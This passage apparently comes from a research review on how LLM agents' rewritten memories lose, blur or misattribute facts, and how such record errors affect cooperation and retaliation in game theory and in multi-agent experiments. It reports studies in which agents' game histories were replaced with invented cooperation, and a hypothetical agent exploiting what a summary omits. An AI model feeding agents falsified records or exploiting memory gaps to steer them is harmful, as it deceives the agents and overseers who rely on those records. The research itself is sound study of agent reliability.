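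An agent can also fail to recall a fact that is still stored. When the agent searched the raw conversations, no facts had been lost, but accuracy with both GPT models fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. As the history grew, it accumulated similar facts about the user's relatives and friends, and the agent increasingly answered with one of those. In a society of agents, an agent trying to recall Ben's promise could similarly answer with a promise made by one of nine others.

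Longer runs of 200 sessions tested facts that keep changing, such as where the user works. GPT-6-luna had the entire history in view, with no summary. When a fact had 6 versions, the model counted them correctly 92% of the time. With 30 versions, it did so 6% of the time, though it still named the latest version in 83% of cases. Counting how many times Ben has broken his word is a similar task, and the full log may not be enough unless something keeps a running count.

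### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

Operators regularly upgrade the models behind their agents. To see what an upgrade does to existing memories, Zhu and colleagues handed each memory to another model of the same family at session 30. The new model did all the writing after that, while the old one kept answering the questions. The researchers compared each run with one that had no switch.

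The largest effect of changing models came when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in maintaining a summary kept alongside the latest session. Of the facts that the memory had held early on, the share still there at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than it would have been without the change. For running summaries, the same handover lowered the share by 22 points, and replacing GPT-6-luna with GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 24. For the notebook, replacing GPT-6-luna with GPT-4o-mini lowered the share by 18 points, while the reverse change raised it by 21.

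Results varied widely around some of these averages. The standard deviation across histories was 50 points for the running summaries that GPT-6-luna handed over, so some lost much more than the average and others gained. Memories that store separate notes or raw text changed by at most 3 points, since the new model had little need to edit what was already there.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that when a new model rewrites a memory, the memory's quality mostly moves toward the level that model reaches on its own. That level can be lower than before, even if the new model is better overall. In an agent society, upgrading the model in week three could therefore remove promises made in week one from the agents' memory.

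Rewriting can also lead an agent to attribute a fact to the wrong person. GPT-4o-mini first recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand in its notebook as a "preferred store". After that, the only note containing the word "cosmetics" was about a neighbour, and the agent gave the neighbour's brand as the user's, although the right name was still in the notebook. The same could happen to a conflict record. If "Ben promised to take at most 10 units" becomes "Ben plans to take about 10 units", a search for promises will miss it and return someone else's.

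### Rewritten lessons compared with raw records

A memory can lose facts, but it can also become misleading. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using agents that write down lessons from their own experience. Their most controlled experiments used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

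One experiment began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its memory after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 54% of them. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate, but the main text gives 46%.) When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing its memory. Both methods used the same solutions, so the damage must have come from the step-by-step updating.

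Nineteen puzzles is a small set, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve in at least one of ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten passes through the puzzles, and the model no longer solved 13 of the 33 in any attempt.

To find out which part of updating a model's memory causes the harm, researchers ran the same puzzles in the same order and limited how the model could change it.

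| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier lessons in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Forbidding it while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 percentage points. Hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, so reading its own earlier lessons seems to have done about as much harm. Rereading like this could make a grudge worse. A summarizer that has just read "Ben is unreliable" might describe his late repayment as another lapse, and the next summarizer would then read about two lapses.

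The lessons were often wrong because they left out the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when the task also required cleaning the object. In the water store, the same error would turn "Cal may take 14 units if Ada consents" into "Cal may take 14 units". When forced to condense its experience at every step, the model also merged records from different kinds of puzzle, even though it could sort them correctly when it had time.

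Stronger models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A coding agent with full control over its own memory was run for 400 steps on each of four recent models. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still better than with no memory. Longer prompts can't explain the decline, because padding them to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

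These scores measure whether a memory helps to solve puzzles, not whether it is true, so a false line that no puzzle depends on would not lower them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that raw records have a practical limit, because the records grow for as long as the agent runs. Still, the comparison is evidence against the assumption that regular tidying can only improve a memory.

### Drift toward a particular tone

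The rewriting described so far has lost or muddled information without favouring any direction, but rewriting can also push every text toward the same result. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested this with six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The first model in a chain received a human-written text, and each later one received the previous model's version, for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts with five chains each, and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

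Two of their measures bear on conflict. A classifier scored toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1. A tool that looks up the emotional value of words scored positivity from −1 to 1. For each combination of model, instruction and measure, the researchers then fitted a straight line from the score of the starting text to the score after 50 steps:

final score = I + s × initial score

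If the slope s is close to 1, texts end up about as far apart as they began. If it is close to 0, they all end up in nearly the same place. Applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor:

position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

As an invented example, let I be 0.3 and s be 0.4 for positivity, which puts the attractor at 0.5 with a strength of 0.6. Each chain of 50 steps then closes 60% of the remaining distance to the attractor. An angry text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after 50 steps, 0.29 after 100 and 0.42 after 150. A glowing text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 after 50 steps and 0.56 after 100. The same attractor can therefore make a quarrel sound milder and a kindness sound less generous.

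Of the study's four measures (toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length), toxicity showed the strongest attraction. Its scores quickly gathered close to 0 whatever the starting text. Positivity depended more on the instruction. Rephrasing left the spread of positivity scores much the same, while the two freer instructions changed it visibly and led to higher positivity. With the Llama models, scores split into two groups. A single straight line describes such a split poorly, because the attractor estimated from it may lie between the groups, where few texts end up.

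One starting text was an angry message that accused someone of making a false accusation and mocking the writer's service in Vietnam. It called the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had continued the text 50 times, it was a farewell to a dead friend. When the model instead took inspiration from the text for 50 rounds, the result was general advice about sincere relationships. The rephrased version kept the complaint and the demand for an apology, but not the insults or the exact quotations the writer had offered as proof. It also described the end of a friendship, whereas the original began by denying that there was one.

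Summarizing an agent's history is closest to rephrasing, so the figures for the freer instructions probably overstate how much a conflict record would drift. A vague prompt such as "reflect on your relationships" gives the model more room to change the record. Perez and colleagues varied only how much the model was allowed to change, from "very minor" to "radical", and found that the attraction for tone grew stronger as the model was allowed to change more.

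The first step also predicted the later ones poorly. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama-3-8B at first, but after nine steps the order had reversed. Chains that mixed these two models often, but not always, settled between the models' own attractors, which makes groups of mixed agents harder to predict. Attractors for toxicity were stronger in the instruction-tuned versions of two models than in their base versions, but their positions hardly differed. In this test, post-training seems to have made rudeness disappear faster without changing where the texts ended up.

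### Accuracy in rumour chains

Agents passing a message along a chain may preserve its content better when they are told to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, reran an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed along a message. The original prompt told them to transmit it "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the message's similarity in meaning to the original fell significantly faster.

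A third version told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The chain without instructions didn't differ significantly from this version (P = 0.079), but that is weak evidence that the two behave alike, because the reported difference was larger than its difference from the accurate version (0.044 against 0.011) and much less certain.

Similarity in meaning is also a crude measure for a conflict record. Adding harmless detail lowers the score, while changing "Ben took 25 units" to "Cal took 25 units" may hardly affect it. The experiment shows that the messages changed more, but not how many became false.

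*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticizes chains like those of Perez and colleagues, because agents that only paraphrase a message never form beliefs from it before passing it on. The objection is reasonable for gossip, where an agent that already distrusts Ben may retell a story differently from one that likes him. It matters less for compaction, where a model also receives a text and an instruction and returns another text.

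An agent compacting its memory may be told to be brief or to make progress on a task, with no mention of accuracy. Two agents discussing a third usually aren't told to be accurate either.

### When retellings look like independent witnesses

A record can become distorted even when every retelling is accurate. Suppose Cal thinks he saw Ben take 25 units and tells two other agents, Dee and Eli. All three then mention it to Ada. Ada's log contains "Dee says Cal told her that Ben took 25 units" and two similar remarks, which her summarizer condenses to "Cal, Dee and Eli all report that Ben took 25 units." This is accurate, but it omits that Dee and Eli heard it from Cal, so a reader could mistake one eyewitness report for three.

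The difference can be large. Say that Ada starts with a 20% belief that Ben took the water, and that a witness is four times as likely to accuse him if he did it than if he didn't. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, each independent accusation multiplies the odds by four:

| What Ada has | Odds that Ben did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One witness | 1 to 1 | 50% |
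| Three independent witnesses | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One witness and two agents who repeat him | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If the summary leaves out who told whom, Ada can't distinguish the last two rows, and she may punish Ben at 94% confidence when the evidence supports 50%. Similarly, if Ada wonders aloud whether Ben took the water and hears it back from Dee a week later, her memory may record Dee's remark as confirmation.

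No study in this area has measured how often an agent's memory creates false corroboration, but several findings suggest that it could happen. The audit of news summaries in web browsers found that summarizers often combined two people's statements into one and attributed it to both. In the CONPACT tests, repeating a constraint made it more likely to survive compaction, so a rumour that several agents repeat would be more likely to stay in the record than Ben's single denial.

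Agents can also agree without any gossip. In one AgingBench case, the user's budgeting app worked with a bank called ZephyrBank, while a similar app owned by someone named Alex worked with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, Zhu and colleagues asked which bank the user's app worked with, and six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. All seven had processed the same conversations, in which one remark about StarlingBank used "it" instead of naming the app. Mem0 had stored that sentence as a separate note, without showing what "it" referred to. Six agents with these memories would seem to confirm each other, but the same history would have misled them all.

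Two more experiments from *The PIMMUR Principles* suggest how agents might respond to such a record. In the first, the auditors gave a false news story to two agents, and the agents then talked in random pairs. When the prompt told agents to favour what they already believed, 56% on average came to believe the story. Without that instruction, the figure was 33%, so false claims still spread, but less than the original study had suggested.

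The second experiment tested the effect of pressure from a majority. Agents answered a question and then learned what others thought, either from a tally such as "10 others chose A" or through a discussion. The odds that they changed their answers were about 1.5 times as high after a tally as after a discussion. A summary that reads "three agents report that Ben took the water" is also a tally, so reducing a conversation to a count of accusers could make an agent more likely to join them, even if the count is right.

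An accusation may also become more polite as agents pass it on. The telephone-game results suggest that insults would disappear after a few retellings, while the accused agent's name could easily remain. Ada might then read a neutral statement that three agents agree Ben broke his promise, and she would have less reason to question it than an angry message from Cal alone.

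## What a distorted record does to trust and retaliation in theory

Game theorists were studying players with unreliable knowledge of each other's moves decades before language models wrote summaries. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but defects, and both players know that it defected. In a perception error, a player makes one move and its partner believes it made the other. A faulty summary causes perception errors, which tend to do more harm. In the simulations in *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, perception errors reduced the success of strategies more than implementation errors did, and above a certain error level the populations settled on defecting every time.

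This work shows how a given error rate would affect players that follow a fixed rule. None of it involves language models or summaries, so applying it to a society of AI agents is an inference.

### Two error rates

Two error rates describe how unreliable a record of moves is. The missed defection rate, q, is the probability that an agent reads a defection as cooperation. The false accusation rate, e, is the probability that it reads cooperation as a defection. In the water store, a summary that omits or excuses Ben's breach raises q, while one that drops Ada's consent to Cal's withdrawal raises e. Replacing Ben's name with Cal's raises both. No known study has measured either rate for a conflict record, so the values below are only illustrations.

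Suppose that Ada and Ben both play tit-for-tat, copying the move they think the other made last, and that every reading has a fresh, independent chance of error. Let x be the probability that each of them cooperates in a given round. Ada cooperates in the next round if Ben cooperated and she read his move correctly, or if he defected and she missed it:

next x = x(1 − e) + (1 − x)q

In the long run x stops changing. Setting both sides equal to x gives xe = (1 − x)q, which means that false accusations end cooperation as often as missed defections restore it. Solving for x gives:

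x = q / (q + e)

The table applies the formula to four records. The first three have the same total error, 22 percentage points. With a perfect record, each player would earn 3 points per round.

| Missed defections (q) | False accusations (e) | Long-run cooperation | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 2.90 |
| 11% | 11% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 2% | 20% | 9% | 1.26 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 2.25 |

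The direction of the error matters so much because tit-for-tat passes every mistake on. Ben copies Ada's move, she copies his copy, and so on. A cooperative chain of replies lasts 1/e rounds on average before a false accusation turns it hostile, and a hostile chain lasts 1/q rounds on average before somebody overlooks a defection. In the first row, that means 50 cooperative rounds for every 5 hostile ones, while in the third row it means 5 cooperative rounds for every 50 hostile ones.

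In the last row, errors of 1% do as much damage in the long run as errors of 11%, because the formula depends only on the ratio of q to e. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. But smaller errors take longer to have their effect. With 1% in each direction, a pair that starts out cooperating still cooperates 68% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 17% after ten rounds at the rates in the third row. For agents that meet a few dozen times in a season, a very accurate record is therefore much better than the long-run result suggests.

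### How far to trust an accusation

Tit-for-tat treats every accusation in the record as true. An agent that knew the error rates could do better. Suppose Ben defects in 100 rounds out of 1,000. With q at 20% and e at 2%, Ada's record contains 80 true accusations and 18 false ones, so an accusation is true 82% of the time. If the rates were swapped, the record would contain 98 true accusations and 180 false ones, and an accusation would be true only 35% of the time.

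Entries that report cooperation are reliable in both cases because Ben rarely defects. They are wrong about 2% of the time in the softer record and 0.3% in the harsher one. So Ada should believe most accusations in a record that tends to soften conflict, but check them before she believes them in a record that tends to harden it. She can't tell from the summary alone which kind she has.

### When missed defections reward a cheat

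Missed defections help two tit-for-tat players because neither is trying to exploit the other, but an exploitative partner can profit from them. Suppose that Ada plays tit-for-tat in a long game, never makes a false accusation (e = 0) and misses a share q of defections.

If Ben alternates between defecting and cooperating, each defection follows a round in which he cooperated. Ada has read that cooperation correctly, so she cooperates and he earns 5. In the next round he cooperates while she responds to his defection. He earns 3 if she missed it, which happens with probability q, and 0 if she noticed it and retaliates. If he defects every time, he earns 5 whenever she missed his last defection and 1 whenever she noticed it.

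| Ben's plan | Average points per round | Better than steady cooperation when |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | (5 + 3q) / 2 | q is above 1/3 |
| Always defect | 1 + 4q | q is above 1/2 |

When q is 20%, Ben does best by cooperating, because alternating earns 2.8 and constant defection 1.8, both less than cooperating earns. Alternating is the best of the three plans when q is between 1/3 and 3/5, and constant defection is best when q is above 3/5.

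The thresholds fall from 33% and 50% to about 26% and 44% if each round has only a 90% chance of being followed by another, because Ben then has less to fear from retaliation. A record that also contains false accusations is easier to exploit than one that is only too lenient, because Ada punishes Ben some of the time even when he cooperates. If e is the rate of false accusations, the first threshold falls to (1 − 2e)/3. At a rate of 10%, Ben gains by alternating once Ada misses more than about 27% of defections.

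### Forgiving on purpose and by accident

Some strategies deliberately overlook defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates but retaliates against only some defections. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) traces it to Molander's paper and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. With the payoffs used here, it forgives one defection in three. This matches the first threshold in the table, which is the most a player can forgive before alternating becomes profitable for its partner.

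Deliberate generosity can repair much of the damage from false accusations. In the harsh record, where q is 2% and e is 20%, cooperation rises from 9% to 72% if both players forgive a third of the defections they read. But that much forgiveness rewards cheating, because the false accusations have already lowered the amount of forgiveness at which cheating becomes worthwhile. The players can forgive at most about 21% of the defections they read without rewarding cheating, which brings cooperation to 59%.

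A tit-for-tat player that misses a third of defections makes the same moves as a generous one that sees every defection and forgives a third of them, but only the generous player knows what it forgave. If Ada knows that Ben withdrew 25 units of water and decides not to retaliate, she can still ask for the water back, warn Cal, or stop forgiving if Ben does it again. She can't do any of this if her summary omits the withdrawal.

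She also can't control how lenient she is unless she knows what share of defections her memory misses. If it misses 20% and she forgives a third of those she notices, 47% go unpunished in total, well above the threshold. To keep the total at a third, she would have to forgive only one in six of the defections she notices.

The thresholds also assume that Ben can't predict which defections Ada will miss. A generous player can keep him from predicting this by choosing at random which defections to forgive. But summaries lose some kinds of material more than others, as the compaction studies found with brief instructions given early in a history. If Ben learns that Ada's memory never keeps a breach he calls an accident, he can call every breach an accident. She would then miss all of them, so an average miss rate of 20% measured before he learned this would not protect her.

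Accidental leniency may not improve relations either. Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* that generosity helps people cope with misunderstandings because it communicates trust. Ben might at first take Ada's silence about the 25 units as a sign of trust, but not if he knows she has no record of them.

How a memory's errors are distributed can matter as much as their average rate. Boerlijst and colleagues prove that some simple strategies, which they call equalizers, give every opponent the same long-run payoff. Suppose Ada always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection one time in three if she cooperated in that round and two times in three if she defected too. With the payoffs used here, Ben then averages exactly 3 points whatever he does. A memory that blurs events in the middle of a feud could miss defections in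 roughly this pattern, and Ben would then gain nothing in the long run by keeping his word.

### Errors that stay in memory

The formula for long-run cooperation assumes a new chance of error at each reading. With a written summary, an agent may read the same wrong line every time until a rewrite changes or removes it. If errors were independent, Ada could cut a 20% error rate to about 10% by reading the record three times and going with the majority, but rereading a false sentence gives her the same wrong information each time.

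An outdated entry in the record has little effect on tit-for-tat, which uses only the other agent's last move. It has much more effect on an agent that refuses to cooperate while its memory lists an unrepaired breach. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of adding a false accusation to the record.

| How long a false accusation stays | Share of rounds with at least one in memory |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 2% |
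| 10 rounds | 18% |
| 50 rounds | 64% |

The summarizer makes mistakes at the same rate in all three rows, but the time the agent spends punishing a partner without cause varies widely.

The grim strategy cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. If two grim players each have a 2% chance of misreading each cooperative move as a defection, the chance that they are still cooperating after each has read 50 moves is 13%. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared endless punishment with limited retaliation in games where players can revise their moves at random times before a deadline. The advantage of limited retaliation grew as players made more mistakes. These mistakes were in the players' actions, not their memories, but the result suggests a risk for agents that rely on summaries. An agent that intends to retaliate only once may retaliate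 again after every compaction if its summary keeps the accusation but drops the retaliation.

### When each agent thinks the other started it

If Ada and Ben have separate summaries, one summary can record a defection that the other doesn't. Strategies that rely on guilt are especially vulnerable to this.

Contrite tit-for-tat gives each player a standing, good or bad. A player who cooperates is in good standing afterward. A player who defects stays in good standing only if he was already in good standing and the other player wasn't. The strategy defects only when the player is in good standing and the partner isn't. If Ben defects by mistake, he loses his good standing. In the next round he regains it by cooperating, while Ada retaliates and keeps hers because her retaliation is justified. Both then go back to cooperating. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the same mistake would start a long series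 of retaliations.

Contrition works very well when all the errors are in implementation. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated 100 populations that began with only unconditional defectors, with a payoff of 5.5 instead of 5 for exploiting a cooperator. In 79, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that haven't adapted to noise. If the other players have adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even faster, without the risk of exploitation.

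*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a fixed strategy can resist invasion by others if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Both a modified tit-for-tat and unconditional defection can be stable in this way, so stability doesn't guarantee cooperation.

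All of this depends on both players knowing who defected. Boerlijst and colleagues work through what happens when one of two contrite players misreads a single move. In the table below, the players are called Ada and Ben, and Ada makes the mistake in round 2.

| Round | Ada's move | Ben's move | According to Ada's record | According to Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody is at fault | Nobody is at fault |
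| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Ben defected without cause | Nobody is at fault |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Ada retaliated with good reason | Ada defected without cause |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Ben defected without cause | Ben retaliated with good reason |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Ada retaliated with good reason | Ada defected without cause |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat. Both players follow a rule designed to end feuds and apply it correctly to what they remember. Each sees its own defections as retaliation and the other's as new offences. When Ada cooperates again in round 4, she thinks the matter is settled, but Ben thinks she is admitting guilt. They average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

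The rule won't end the feud, but a second error could. If Ada misses Ben's defection in round 4, both will cooperate in round 5. So a softened record can undo the damage from a hardened one, but only by luck.

Keeping more of the transcript doesn't reliably fix the problem. If Ada and Ben have been taking turns to defect for 200 rounds, the last 100 rounds look the same whoever started. Boerlijst and colleagues use this argument to show that no finite memory of moves can replace a record of standing. A very short summary could preserve standing with one word per agent, even when a long extract can't. But if that word is wrong, the extract can't be used to correct it.

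Some strategies recover from a misreading even if nobody establishes who was at fault. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they didn't. If Ada misreads Ben's cooperation as a defection, she defects in the next round, both defect in the one after, and then both cooperate again. But Pavlov is easy to exploit. With the payoffs used here, a partner who keeps defecting against it earns 5 in one round and 1 in the next, the same total as for two rounds of mutual cooperation, and any chance that the game will end after the first of those rounds makes defecting the better choice. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov isn't robust.

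Boerlijst and colleagues propose a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. Defecting against it earns 7 points over three rounds (5, 1 and 1), while cooperating would have earned 9. Prudent Pavlov also recovers from a misread move, and it keeps track only of the reasons for its own defections, so two players don't have to agree about each other's standing. It also copes if a player misremembers its own move. Boerlijst and colleagues consider this mistake less likely than misremembering a partner's move, but it may be no less likely for an agent that learns about its own past from a summary.

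### Private reputations in a whole population

In a larger society, agents also judge partners by how those partners have treated others, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity. A social norm specifies whom to help and which acts earn a good or bad reputation. Helping an agent with a good reputation should count as good, and refusing to help should count as bad. Norms differ mainly in how they judge behavior toward agents with bad reputations.

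Earlier research had identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when players agree on each other's reputations. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested them in populations where each player keeps its own record. In each round, one player could give up some of its own payoff to help another. Each of the other players had a 90% chance of observing the choice, and anyone who learned of it had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help.

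One error can spread well beyond the agents involved. Suppose Ada's record wrongly gives Ben a bad reputation, so she refuses to help him and believes she is right to. Everyone else sees her turn away an agent in good standing, and her own reputation falls. Some norms also condemn helping a bad agent. Under those norms, if Dee helps Ben, Ada will think badly of Dee as well.

Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 players imitate whoever was doing well. The players had three options, which were to follow one of the eight norms, help everyone or help no one. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. The table gives the results for the five named norms.

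| Norm | Share of the time players used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | Recovers from any single disagreement, but slowly |
| Staying | 24.4% | Gives way to helping everyone, which lets defectors in |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | Often gives defectors good reputations |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | Reputations become random |
| Judging | 50.0% | Everyone ends up with a bad reputation and nobody helps |

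Of the three other norms, one did about as well as the staying norm and two almost disappeared. Stern judging had been among the most successful norms when reputations were public. Even consistent standing rarely brought average cooperation above 65%. When everyone used consistent standing and observed every interaction, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

These results don't separate missed defections from false accusations, because both had the same probability. The players also made their errors independently and didn't talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail under private information may work when agents share and discuss what they know. Agents in a society talk, which could make their records more consistent, but gossip can also lead them to agree on something false. Limiting reputations to "good" and "bad" may also contribute to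 the problem. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that finer grades of reputation can make cooperation more stable.

How fast a population recovers from a disagreement depends on the norm. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the two grades with a continuous scale and finds that the key factor is how helping a bad agent affects a good agent's reputation. Dee is in the good agent's position when she helps Ben.

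Agents that all read the same record will agree on its contents even when it is wrong. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which norms are stable when reputations are public and errors still occur. Stern judging is stable only if the benefit of help exceeds its cost by a margin that grows without limit as observers mistake more defections for cooperation. A shared summary that regularly played down defections could therefore undermine cooperation even if all the agents agreed.

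Agents might respond to unreliable reputations by relying on their own dealings with each partner. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two earlier simulation studies in which players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. That works if a player's memory of its own dealings is more accurate than what it hears from others. When the same summarizer condenses both, an agent's record of what a partner did to it may be no more accurate than what other agents told it about that partner.

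## What experiments with language-model agents show

The theory of misread moves assumes players that follow a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. A language-model agent follows no such rule, so it might ignore a defection in its record or never cooperate again after seeing one. A few experiments have altered what these agents can see of their past games, and the results are direct evidence that the content of a record changes how agents treat each other. But those records were lists of moves and points, so applying the results to written summaries is an inference.

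### Replacing the past with invented cooperation

The closest test comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Before every move, an agent saw a list of recent rounds and wrote out its reasoning. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, agents became less cooperative as the list grew. (Longer records don't always have this effect. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), the older model Llama 2 returned to full cooperation when it could see the whole game, but kept defecting when it saw only the last ten rounds.)

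The decline could come from what the longer lists contained or from the difficulty of reading a long text. To find out which, Liu and colleagues kept the list at 80 rounds and changed its contents. They used a Trust Game in which each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator can earn up to 20 points and leaves the cooperator with 0 or 2. The researchers kept the most recent X rounds and replaced all the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

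The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative. The last row comes from separate games in which agents saw only two real rounds.

| Rounds shown | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| 20 invented, 60 real | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 30.1 |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |
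| 60 invented, 20 real | 24.8 | 18.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| 70 invented, 10 real | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| 75 invented, 5 real | 73.2 | 31.9 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 37.9 |
| 78 invented, 2 real | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |
| 2 real only | 51.2 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 37.8 |

Every row except the last used a list of 80 rounds, so the list's length can't explain the differences between those rows. With 78 invented rounds, four of the five models cooperated more than eight times as often as they did with a true record. Mistral changed much less, and it cooperated slightly less with a half-invented record than with a true one.

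Each figure is an average of only three runs. For Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation was 29 points with 10 real rounds and 35 points with 40, so its middle values are very uncertain.

Both players probably saw the altered record. Liu and colleagues describe two agents in ordinary self-play and mention no partner with a true record, though they don't state that both lists were changed. This matters because the list ended with real rounds from the same game. Two agents that both read about a friendly past were more likely to cooperate, and their cooperation then appeared in the next list as real rounds. The false record therefore became partly true, which could not have happened if the partner had kept defecting.

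### Hiding defections and inventing cooperation

The replacement removed real defections, much as an omission does, and added cooperation that never happened. Comparing the true 80-round record with the two-round record gives an estimate of the effect of removal alone. For Gemma, showing only the last two rounds raised cooperation by 42 percentage points, and adding 78 invented rounds raised it by another 33. For GPT-OSS-20B, the increases were 25 and 8 points. The split is approximate because the first step also shortens the list and the second lengthens it again.

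So leaving old quarrels out of a summary might be enough to make agents more cooperative, even if the summary doesn't invent any kindness, at least in a game like this one.

A second experiment left some defections in the invented rounds. It used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower amount, and the higher claimant then gives 2 points to the lower one. Each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so Liu and colleagues counted only a claim of 5 as cooperation.

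The researchers invented two sets of records. In the first, both players claimed 5 every time. For the second, they drew moves in the proportions that agents actually played, then pushed each move to an extreme, so that a 3 became a 2 and a 4 became a 5. This makes some moves look more cooperative and others less. Both Llama models almost always cooperated, whatever records they saw. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves for the other three models.

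| Rounds shown | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real | 35.3 | 2.7 | 16.6 |
| 78 invented with defections, 2 real | 94.5 | 3.1 | 28.8 |
| 78 invented without defections, 2 real | 99.0 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the benefit of the invented record disappeared when it contained defections. Gemma cooperated almost as much with the mixed record as with the friendly one, possibly because turning every 4 into a 5 made the past look better than it was. Some of Gemma's results with more real rounds also varied by about 50 points between runs. This experiment is closer to a partly wrong summary than replacing the whole record was, but the models responded too differently to support a general rule about partial errors.

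### Two agents with different records of one game

If Ada and Ben keep separate summaries, one may cover the whole season while the other starts after the latest compaction. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by pairing an agent that saw a true record of 2 rounds with a copy of the same model that saw a true record of 80.

| Cooperative moves in the mixed pair (%) | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Mistral-7B |
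|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that saw 2 rounds | 38.0 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 40.7 |
| Agent that saw 80 rounds | 17.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 30.5 |

The agent with the shorter record cooperated more in all five pairs. Except with Mistral, it cooperated less than it would have with a partner whose record was equally short, and the agent with the longer record cooperated more than it would have with a partner whose record was equally long. Each agent therefore seems to have affected the other. However, the agent with the shorter record was always Player 1, and according to the study, the game's payoffs depend on a player's role, so the roles may explain part of the difference in cooperation.

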